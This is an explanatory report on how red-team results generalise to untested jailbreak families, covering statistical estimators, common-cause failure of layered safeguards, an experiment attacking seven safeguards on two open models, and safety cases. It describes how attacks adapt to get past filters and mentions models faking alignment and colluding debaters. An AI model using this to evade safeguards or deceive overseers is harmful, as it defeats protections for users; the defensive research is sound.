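The calculation for several families depends on m, the number of untested families, which nobody knows. Ecologists have the same difficulty with species, because a survey of a forest will catch common insects many times and miss many rare ones. They use the Good–Turing estimate, which relies on the species that appear exactly once. If f₁ species appear once in a sample of n observations, the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen species is about f₁/n.

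Suppose a developer invites the public to attack a model and receives 50 successful attacks. Of these, 20 use role-play, 14 use encodings, 9 use persuasion, 2 use translation, 2 use poetry, and the other 3 each use a method that appears only once. If we removed one attack at random, its method would be missing from the remaining 49 only if it was one of those last three. We can therefore estimate the chance that the next successful attack uses a new method as about 3/50, or 6%.

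A related formula estimates the number of types still missing as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of types that appear twice. In this example it gives 9/4, or about two more methods.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these estimates to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find bugs in other software. The types are the paths that an input can take through the code. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had caused no crash, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. An input that exposed an unknown bug would count as a new type, so these figures are also upper bounds on the chance that AFL's next input exposes one.

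Such estimates could replace a lot of guesswork. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, and individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extended the idea to machine learning by measuring the total probability of all situations that appear fewer than τ times in a model's data. With τ = 1, this is the quantity that Good–Turing estimates. Situations with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the probability in both datasets tested, one from wearable motion sensors and the other of diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

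The 95% depends heavily on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the situations. In one set of sensor data, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity turned 14 situations into 78, and the measure rose. Sample size also matters, since 275 admissions could supply five examples each of at most 55 diagnoses. Pal and colleagues also used only the observed frequencies, which give no weight to situations that never appeared. A red team using the measure would also have to decide where one attack family ends and another begins, and could make its coverage look better by defining families broadly.

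The Good–Turing estimate can be too high or too low. It will be too low if the search improves, because the chance of finding a particular error then rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimates for adaptive fuzzers substantially understated the risk, and that reaching the intended level of safety might take orders of magnitude more testing. An attacking model that learns from refusals would also make the estimate too low.

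The estimate will be too high if new types tend to arrive together. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which one input reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The estimated probability of a discovery jumps from 0.04 to more than 10, although a probability can't exceed 1. They recommend counting the inputs that contain something seen only once, instead of the new pieces. In a red-team report, a single attack that combined three new methods would then count once.

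For security, the more serious difficulty is that an adversary chooses the next attack. The 6% in the example is valid if the next attack comes from the same crowd, behaving as before. An attacker who reads the developer's report and avoids all eight methods is certain to use a new one. The estimate that 94% of attacks use known methods describes the crowd's habits, not the model's resistance to the other 6%.

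A planned red-team exercise doesn't even give a valid estimate for its own future attempts. If the team runs each of five methods a hundred times, no method appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero however many methods the team left out. The estimate also can't cover attacks that the testing tool can't produce. Böhme gives the example of a flaw in an Android app that only a low battery triggers. A fuzzer that can't simulate battery levels will never find it. The estimate therefore gives assurance only against attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or weaker tool.

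### Very low failure rates

Even if all these assumptions held, testing could support only modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini reached this conclusion for software on which lives depend. A well-known target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They considered a program that fails at a constant average rate and has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who starts with no information about that rate. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

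t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When the future period t equals the clean period t₀, the chance of no failure is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance that the next thousand will be clean, and an even chance of a billion clean hours would require a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Similarly, 10,000 failed attacks give roughly an even chance that the next 10,000 of the same kind will also fail. If attackers make 10,000 such attempts a day on a popular product, there is roughly an even chance that one will succeed on the first day.

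An observer could reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief. But to conclude after a thousand hours of testing that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the observer must have believed roughly that before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered where such a belief might come from, including success with similar products, and concluded that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software were. A language model's developer might cite the robustness of the model's previous version. But Fable 5.1 did much worse against persuasion than Fable 5, although the change of attacker may explain part of the difference.

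Fixing each weakness as it appears has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined a command and control system in which, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear early, so those that remain rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

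*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright (1997) showing that, after a repair, it is more cautious to keep the earlier failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to start a new count. A developer who patches a jailbreak and then reports a thousand clean attempts should therefore also report the successful attack that led to the patch.

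All these results depend on test inputs that are statistically representative of real use. A fault that ordinary operation triggers once in 5,000 years may be tolerable in an aircraft. But an attacker who discovers an input that triggers such a fault in a chatbot can send it the same day and publish it for others, so its rarity among ordinary messages then gives almost no protection.

Engineers who test bridges can rely on continuity, since a bridge that carries a heavy load will also carry a slightly lighter one. Böhme, citing work by Rushby in 1992, notes that software has no such continuity. Böhme argues that statistical estimates don't need it, which is correct as long as future cases come from the same source as the tested ones, but they no longer do when an attacker chooses a new family.

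In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still thought their main conclusion was valid, but stressed that they had never set one numerical limit for all systems. Cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the testing equipment and the judge of success had become more important. Red teams that run millions of automated attacks have the same problem. If the judge misses half of the real successes, the upper bound after a clean result is 6/n instead of 3/n, and running twice as many attempts makes up the difference. But if the judge can't recognise harmful instructions in some encoding, more attempts won't reduce the bound for attacks that produce instructions in that encoding.

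## What does common-cause failure analysis add?

Companies often protect a chatbot with several safeguards, such as refusal training, an input filter and an output classifier, and hope that each will stop some attacks that the others miss. If each of the three missed 1% of attacks and their failures were independent, only one attack in a million would get past them all. But this calculation is wrong if one feature of an attack, such as a language that none of the safeguards handles well, defeats all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because several components fail for the same reason.

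The nuclear industry has studied common-cause failures for decades, because one flood can disable every emergency pump in a room. Its methods are relevant to untested attack families because the analyst starts from the safeguards, rather than from a list of tests, and looks for conditions that would make them all fail together. If such a condition exists, an attacker may be able to create it, even if no red team has tried.

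### The method

The standard procedures come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), also known as NUREG/CR-4780, divide the work into four stages: model how the system can fail, identify groups of components that might fail together, estimate how often they do, and calculate the effect on the whole system. The International Atomic Energy Agency later summarised the framework in *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992). For someone who also wants to reduce the risk, the work comes down to five steps:

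1. List the components that back one another up.
2. Find what they share.
3. Trace what could trigger the shared weakness.
4. Estimate how much it adds to the chance of failure.
5. Reduce it through diversity or separation.

The list should include only components that could each prevent the harm alone. Two emergency pumps qualify if either can cool the reactor. An input filter and an output classifier may each stop a jailbreak that asks for dangerous instructions, but the classifier may not stop a prompt injection that makes an agent forward a private document. The same product can therefore have three layers of protection against one kind of attack and only one against another.

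Analysts look for similarities that could make components fail together. A later NRC report, citing the NUREG/CR-5485 guidelines, describes a group at risk as components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For AI safeguards, the equivalent questions are which model each was built on, what data it was trained on, and which attacks its developers used to test it.

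A shared feature is dangerous only if something can trigger it. The NRC's procedures separate the root cause, which explains why a component failed, from the coupling mechanism, which explains how that cause affected several components. A root cause may be a hardware fault, a human error, or an event inside or outside the plant. If a technician sets every valve wrongly by following a faulty procedure, the procedure is the root cause, and its use on every valve is the coupling mechanism. In a chatbot, the root cause might be a request in a rare language, and the coupling mechanism might be that the developer built both the filter and the classifier on a model that performs poorly in that language.

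Nuclear analysts estimate the risk of common-cause failure from records of past failures. The NRC's procedures cite a database of 2,654 events from 1972 to 1981, of which 113, or about 4%, were common-cause events. No single plant had enough of them for a reliable estimate, so analysts had to use data from the whole industry and judge whether each event could happen at their plant. The NRC also adjusts the estimated probability of common-cause failure when it assesses a deficiency that could have affected every redundant component in a system. Similarly, a company that learns that a jailbreak gets past its input filter should lower its confidence in any other safeguard with the same weakness.

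The last step is to make the components less alike or keep them further apart. A plant might put its second pump in another room and drive it with steam instead of electricity. A company might enforce a payment limit in ordinary code, so that persuading the model isn't enough to move the money.

The earlier steps affect the result more than the arithmetic does. In a European exercise that began in 1984, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency water system at a German reactor. According to the NRC's procedures, most of the variation the analysts introduced came from their qualitative work. Once the teams agreed on how the system worked and how to interpret the data, the choice among established formulas made little difference.

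### How much a shared cause costs

The simplest of those formulas is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into two groups: a share β that comes from causes that also defeat its partner, and a share 1 − β that is independent. If each of two safeguards misses a proportion p of attacks, the chance that both miss the same attack is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each safeguard fails with probability p = 0.01 and only a tenth of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. If the failures were fully independent, it would be 0.0001, so the shared cause makes joint failure about eleven times as likely.

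In this model, adding a third safeguard with the same weakness barely helps. The chance that all three fail independently is less than one in a million, but the shared weakness keeps the total chance that all three fail at about 0.001. Keeping the original two safeguards and halving β reduces the chance that both fail to about 0.0006. A company with two similar filters should therefore usually try to make them less alike before buying a third.

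The model can underestimate the benefit of a third layer because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every component. The multiple Greek letter model, which the NRC's procedures also cover, adds a parameter for the share of common-cause failures that reach a third component. If that share is one half in the example, the probability that all three safeguards fail together is about 0.0005.

Engineers without enough failure records can estimate β from a checklist. Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, assigns points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training. The total corresponds to a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit, or between 1% and 10% for sensors and the equipment that carries out the safety action. The checklist covers hardware failures, and nobody has calibrated a similar one for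 AI safeguards. The β of 0.1 above is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any product.

### Some inputs are hard for every safeguard

Two safeguards can fail together even if they share no code, data or developer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed this for programs written separately to do the same job. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If two programs fail independently on any given input, the chance that both fail on an input drawn at random is

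E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. Joint failure equals the squared average only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 10% of inputs defeat each of two layers half the time, and the other 90% defeat each layer 1% of the time. Each layer then fails 5.9% of the time on average, so if the two failed independently, both would fail about 0.35% of the time. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 2.5%, which is about seven times as high. Almost all of these joint failures come from the 10% of inputs that are hardest for both layers.

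Deliberately making the layers different can reduce joint failures further. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods, for which different inputs may be difficult. If 10% of inputs are still difficult for each layer, but no input is difficult for both, the joint failure rate drops to about 0.001, which is lower than independence would predict. Two safeguards with the same average failure rate can therefore be a good or a bad combination, depending on which inputs each one fails on.

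### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. At the time, some engineers proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write several versions and combining their outputs by vote. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs.

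Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The published counts imply that two programs chosen at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, while squaring the average failure rate gives about 0.5 in a million.

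Supporters of multiversion programming objected that the students lacked experience and that the experiment hadn't followed the technique's strict development rules. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that extra versions were useless. Their own data showed a large benefit, with groups of three versions that decided by majority vote failing about 19 times less often, on average, than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. Professional teams might have had different results, but the experiment shows that having different people write the versions isn't enough to justify multiplying their failure rates.

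### Seven safeguards on two models

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, brought the question to language models. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a small open model that refuses relatively little, and repeated the work on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses much more. The safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model itself finds improbable;
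- a token-anomaly check, which looks for unusual surface patterns without using a model;
- a guard model, a separate network that classifies both the user's message and the answer;
- two probes, simple classifiers that read the target model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer;
- a priming prompt, which instructs the model to refuse harmful requests;
- a perturbation aggregator, which slightly garbles several copies of the message, gets an answer to each, and returns an answer of the majority type.

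The main attack searched for combinations of framing sentences to put around each of 100 forbidden requests and kept the combinations that worked best. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against each safeguard, and it adapted to each one. Without any safeguard, it succeeded on 74% of requests to Vicuna. Five safeguards left the rate between 72% and 75%. The aggregator lowered it to 65% and the guard model to 3%.

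"Failing together" can mean three things. Two safeguards may let the same forbidden request through when the attacker prepares a separate message for each. They may both let through the same message. Or the attacker may get a request past the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three, because none of them determines the others.

#### The same request, attacked separately

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which of the 100 requests got past each safeguard in a pair. They measured the overlap with a correlation, φ, which is 1 if the same requests got past both safeguards and 0 if the overlap is what chance would predict. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

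But they also ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, as a control. The lists of successes from those runs had an average correlation of 0.620, with a range of 0.564 to 0.658. Five of the 15 pairs were above that average, but by at most 0.026, and the uncertainty in each pair's own figure was many times larger than that. When a human annotator's labels replaced the automated judge's wherever both were available, none of the 15 pairs was above the control average. A second attack gave a similar result, with one pair slightly above the control.

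Most of the correlation on Vicuna arose because some forbidden requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for program inputs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation dropped from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. On Llama 2, the same adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation, so request difficulty is not always the main explanation.

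The experiment therefore doesn't show that the safeguards fail through a shared mechanism, because the same correlation appeared with no safeguards in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a shared mechanism because nearly all of the safeguards work on or around the same model. The correlation that remained after the adjustment could also come from how the benchmark's requests were chosen, or from using one automated judge for every safeguard. To test for a shared mechanism, researchers would have to change the underlying model and keep everything else the same. The result isn't evidence that the safeguards fail independently either, since the correlations were far above zero and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest shared weakness.

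The distinction affects what a company should do next. If two filters share a blind spot, replacing one may help. If some requests are inherently easier to get answered, a different filter may miss them too, and training the model on those requests may work better.

#### The same message

A deployed system sends the same message through every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 messages from their searches on Vicuna and tested each safeguard on all of them. Neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any messages, so their results had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the results from using no safeguard. Four of the seven safeguards returned the model's own answer to nearly every message, while the guard model blocked 786 of the 800.

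On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 messages, but most of those would have failed anyway, so its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. A safeguard can therefore have a high block rate even when removing it would change almost nothing.

#### The whole system

A developer who has tested six safeguards separately might predict that the combination will let through only the requests that got past all six. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, that prediction was 47.3% of requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six combined on Vicuna, 57.3% got through. The best single safeguard had let through 64.7%, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as predicted.

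Multiplying the six success rates would have given about 14%, a much worse prediction. This is partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts the same refusals six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47.3% and 57.3% to interactions between safeguards. Luck in the search may explain much of it. Two undefended runs that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on

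0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

of them. The two probes blocked nothing in the attacks aimed at them, and the predicted rate for the pair was also about 67%, while the assembled pair admitted 75%. The prediction was too low because it required two separate random searches to succeed, whereas an attack on the pair needs only one. With six safeguards, a request drops out of the prediction if any one of six searches happens to miss it.

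Whichever explanation is right, the prediction made the system look safer than it was. The same happened on Llama 2, where the six layers let through 6.3% of requests and the prediction was 1.3%. With the guard model added as a seventh layer, Vicuna's full system let through 2.3%, only slightly less than the 3% that the guard model let through alone. On Llama 2, none of 300 attempts got past all seven layers.

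The evidence that safeguards interact is stronger for harmless requests, because those tests involve no random search. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts. Together they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. On a second set, made up of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the combined system refused 398 of 400. The undefended model had refused 8% of the first set and 16% of the second. Few companies could sell a chatbot that refuses so much, so most of the protection from the full stack would not be available in practice.

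#### A second attack family

The most useful result for judging resistance to untested attack families came from a different attack, in which a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own message. This attack tried a median of 24 candidate messages per request, compared with 720 for the first attack. It succeeded less often than the first attack against six of the seven safeguards, but more often against the guard model (19% compared with 3%).

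The guard model had seemed to be the only safeguard worth keeping, and a test with the first attack alone would have supported that decision. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that about 81% of the second family's attempts still failed against it. But about 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard model made little visible difference to this attack. (The comparison may be unfair to the guard model, because attacks on safeguards started from messages that had been optimised against the undefended model and then had extra time to improve.)

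The likelihood filter's results varied even more. It blocked every message that carried a meaningless string and none of the 100 fluent messages from the main search, so an average block rate would misrepresent its performance on both kinds. A developer who knew how the filter worked could have predicted both results, since likelihood filters let fluent text through. Tracing the causes of failures can therefore identify some dangerous attack families before anyone tests them.

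These results come from two small models released in 2023 and one set of 100 requests, so the percentages are poor guides to current products. Researchers also learn less about common causes from measuring correlations when safeguards are strong, because a safeguard that stops almost everything has too few failures to compare with those of another.

### Do alignment methods share failures?

Developers also combine alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. In the beta-factor model with β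 = 0.1, the figure would be about 1%, so even a small shared cause makes joint failure about 100 million times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They found the most overlap among three techniques that fit easily into current training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer. A related technique uses another AI model as the rater. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In Dung and Mai's analysis, five conditions threaten all three:

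- the model's abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps;
- the model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned;
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations in the intended way.

The last condition is closest to the problem of untested attacks, and it threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai think it would perform much worse, so companies would have reasons not to build it.

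They see more promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and adjust the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. A model that only pretends to be aligned could defeat representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Representation engineering would also be unaffected if the debaters secretly cooperated, which could undermine debate. Only the last condition in the list threatens both techniques, but nobody has shown that they work well together.

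Dung and Mai's analysis is based on arguments rather than experiments. Their table identifies failure conditions that techniques share, but not how often those conditions arise or whether two techniques would fail in the same cases when they do. Some of the classifications are also uncertain. The table lists iterated amplification, in which a human breaks tasks into smaller ones for AI systems, as having no problems with deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai describe both as possible in the text. They call their work exploratory. Like the early steps in a nuclear analysis, it identifies combinations that deserve testing, but can't provide a β for any of them.

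### Causes that AI safeguards can share

The table lists four common causes to look for in a product with several safeguards. The examples come from Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment on Vicuna, and the last column gives possible remedies.

| Shared cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | The likelihood filter and both probes depended on signals from Vicuna itself, and the main attack got past all three | Add a safeguard built on another model, or a check in ordinary code |
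| Same training data | The two probes learned from the same examples and had the highest correlation of any pair, though only slightly above the control | Train safeguards on data from separate sources |
| Same grader | The automated judge declined to score 240 responses, and a second judge counted 167 of them as successful attacks | Use a second judge and have people check a sample |
| Same list of known attacks | The guard model admitted 3% of requests under one attack and 19% under another | Test with a family that nobody used to design or select the safeguards |

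A shared grader is a different kind of problem from the others. It doesn't make the safeguards fail, but it can hide the failures of several of them at once. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted the unscored responses as failed attacks, the measured success rates would have been 7 to 9 percentage points too low for most of the safeguards. Those safeguards would all have looked better for the same reason, and comparing them with one another wouldn't have revealed the mistake. (The guard model's rate would not have changed, because the judge scored all of its responses to the main attack.)

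Diversity between safeguards is hard to verify. Two filters from different vendors may both be adapted from the same open model, and two models from different developers may share much of their training text. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer more predictably between models that represent text similarly, which suggests that a different brand is weak evidence of diversity. A company should ask each vendor what its safeguard was built on before counting it as a separate layer.

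### Where the comparison with hardware fails

Nuclear analysts had ten years of recorded events from many plants, and pumps of one type tend to fail in similar ways for a long time. AI developers have no comparable public record of which safeguards failed together, and they change their models every few months, so an old estimate of β may describe a combination of safeguards that no longer exists. These estimates are uncertain even in the nuclear industry, which has much better records, and the NRC report on component groups warns that the uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the risk.

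With AI safeguards, the larger danger is underestimating common-cause failure, because an attacker, unlike a flood, deliberately looks for the shared cause. In the example based on Eckhardt and Lee's formula, two layers failed together on 2.5% of randomly chosen inputs. An attacker who has learned to recognise the difficult tenth of inputs can use only those, which raises the rate to 25% even though the safeguards haven't changed. After ten independent attempts with different such inputs, the chance of at least one success is 94%.

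For the same reason, β depends on the mixture of attacks that a pair of safeguards faces, which the attackers choose. Alotaibi and Ahmed make a similar point, and suggest treating any estimate of diversity from a weak attacker as an upper bound. They also cite McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence, so an attacker may not need a shared cause.

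Separation is also harder to achieve for safeguards that read text. Moving a pump to another room protects it from a flood in the first, but a classifier has to read a persuasive message to do its job, whichever server it runs on. The closest equivalent to physical separation is a safeguard whose decision doesn't depend on interpreting the attacker's text. For example, an agent without permission to send email can't be talked into sending one by any family of attack. An engineer can inspect why this protection extends to untested attacks, but it covers only harms that removing a permission can prevent, and the agent loses a useful function.

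## How can testing be designed to say more about untested attacks?

A company that can't prevent a harm by removing one of an AI system's permissions has to rely on tests, and on an argument that the results apply to untested attacks. It can write this argument as a safety case, which lists the evidence and assumptions behind the claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Because each assumption is listed separately, testers can see which ones concern untested attacks and design tests of those assumptions.

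*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case against deliberate misuse. In the first, developers argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. In the second, they accept that it is, and use red teaming to argue that the safeguards are strong enough. According to the paper, red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

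### From red-team hours to expected harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to relate test results to untested attacks. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

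The developer starts with a set of harmful requests, which experts choose to represent what such a novice would ask. Red teamers then try to get answers, taking the requests in any order and wording them however they like. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. The result for each red teamer is a curve showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfill after a given amount of time.

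Account bans would keep interrupting this search, so the developer leaves the accounts open and tells red teamers when they would have lost one. The developer then adds the time they would have needed to replace it. A second red team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

The developer then combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend to estimate how long it takes to fulfil any number of requests. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly because they consider this extrapolation difficult. A curve that has been flat for weeks can jump when someone finds a universal jailbreak.

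An "uplift model" turns the time estimates into expected harm per year:

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. Safeguards reduce the harm by making attempts take longer. Suppose a novice needs r answers and can get Q per day from the unguarded model. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes E(r) extra days, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the chance of success that r/Q days would have given without safeguards.

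For example, suppose 50 novices a year make an attempt, each needs 200 answers and can get ten a day, and those who get them all have a 10% chance of success. If 40% would persist for the 20 days this takes, the unguarded model would lead to two successes a year. Now suppose the red team's curves show that evading the safeguards takes another 40 days. If only 5% would persist for 60 days, the expected number falls to 0.25. (To find the assistant's own contribution, the developer would subtract the successes expected without any AI.) But the red team's estimate of E(r) covers only the methods it tried. If an attack from an untested family cut the extra 40 days to two, the expected number would rise back to almost two a year.

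### Do the red team's methods stand for real attackers' methods?

Clymer and colleagues claim that red teamers are, on average, more competent than individual novices, and have comparable resources and strong incentives. Their evidence is that the developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them well for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The contractors also know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would, and the developer doesn't train on their queries except through its routine patching.

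None of this shows that their methods include the ones real attackers will use. Ten experts who learned from the same papers could spend a thousand hours on four families of attack and miss a fifth that a novice could copy from a forum. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by recommending a diverse team whose members can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. But they also suggest dropping contractors who do much worse than the others, which could remove someone who has spent a month on an unfamiliar method that doesn't work yet.

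As a further protection against this mistake, the developer in the safety case keeps testing after release and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the threshold. In a simulation with example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attempts take so long. A developer could therefore be wrong about an untested family and still keep the risk acceptable, as long as it noticed in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests. A prompt injection, for example, can cause harm with a single message.

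Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, study how such arguments fail. They call a doubt about a safety case a "defeater". In the example above, defeaters would include a set of requests that omits an easier route to the harm, a judge that misses successful attacks, and an attack family the red team never tried. Because developers have blind spots about their own systems, Barrett and colleagues recommend giving outsiders the explicit task of finding flaws in the argument.

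Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer must be in each part of an argument. They used a fragment of a different safety case, which argues that a model isn't capable of serious cyber harm. The fragment had seven components, all necessary and assumed to be independent. For 95% confidence in the whole, the developer needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If confidence in one component were only 80%, confidence in the whole would fall to about 77%, and even certainty about the other six would raise it only to 80%. A developer who doubts that its red team's methods are representative should therefore work on that claim before refining the rest. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help, and different test designs can supply them.

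The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, describes a process for developers to evaluate their safeguards. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence with help from third parties, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Stating the requirement first makes it harder to narrow the threat model later to fit the results.

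### Holding out families

The most direct way to test whether a defence resists new methods is to attack it with a held-out family of attacks. A good result shows that the defence can resist at least one family it wasn't built for. But that is only one family, and under the uniform prior used earlier for untested families, the next one still has a one-in-three chance of breaking the system.

A developer with six families of attacks can learn more by building six versions of a filter, leaving a different family out of each version's training and then testing the version on that family. If all six pass, the chance that an untested family succeeds would fall to one in eight, provided that untested families are no more dangerous than these six. This is practical for a small filter but rarely for a large model. The results also describe six filters that the developer won't deploy, since it will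 normally train the final version on all six families.

Held-out tests can give misleading results if developers see a poor score, adjust the filter and test again, because they are then fitting the filter to the held-out family of attacks. Someone outside the defence team should therefore keep the attacks and limit how often developers can test against them. Published jailbreaks may also appear in the web text that models train on, so an unpublished family gives a more reliable test.

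### Separate red teams

Shah and colleagues recommend separating the red team from the safeguards' developers so that they are less likely to share blind spots. Outside teams can find serious weaknesses. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI gave them.

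Testers can also use two red teams that don't exchange methods to estimate how many working attack methods both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 and the other finds 10, with four in common. The second team found a third of the first team's methods. If it also found a third of all working methods, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 18 different methods between them, so about 12 remain unfound.

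This estimate will be too low if both teams read the same papers and try the same well-known attacks first, because the overlap makes their search look more complete than it was. It will be too high if the teams specialise in different families of attack. If neither team finds anything, the estimate can't be calculated, and the developer knows only that two teams failed to find an attack.

### Testing each safeguard and the whole system

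When a red team adapts its attacks to one safeguard at a time, the results show how much protection each safeguard provides and what the company would lose if that safeguard failed. Shah and colleagues suggest loosening a safeguard's thresholds to make the system easier to attack, which can produce failures to study when testing at full strength produces none. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that tests with and without safeguards are both necessary, and that companies rarely publish the two together.

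The comparison is misleading if the red team spends unequal effort on the safeguards. If the team spends a hundred hours attacking an input filter and five attacking an output classifier, the classifier may look stronger only because the team barely attacked it. The company also can't multiply the separate success rates to estimate how often an attack would get past every safeguard, because the safeguards may fail for the same reason.

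To support a claim about the product, the red team has to attack the assembled system. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) observes that a large portion of research concentrates on jailbreaking models, a narrower target. However, testing the whole system may not reveal which component stopped a failed attack. If a filter stopped every attack, the test provides little evidence about the model behind it, and an attack that gets past the filter may succeed easily.

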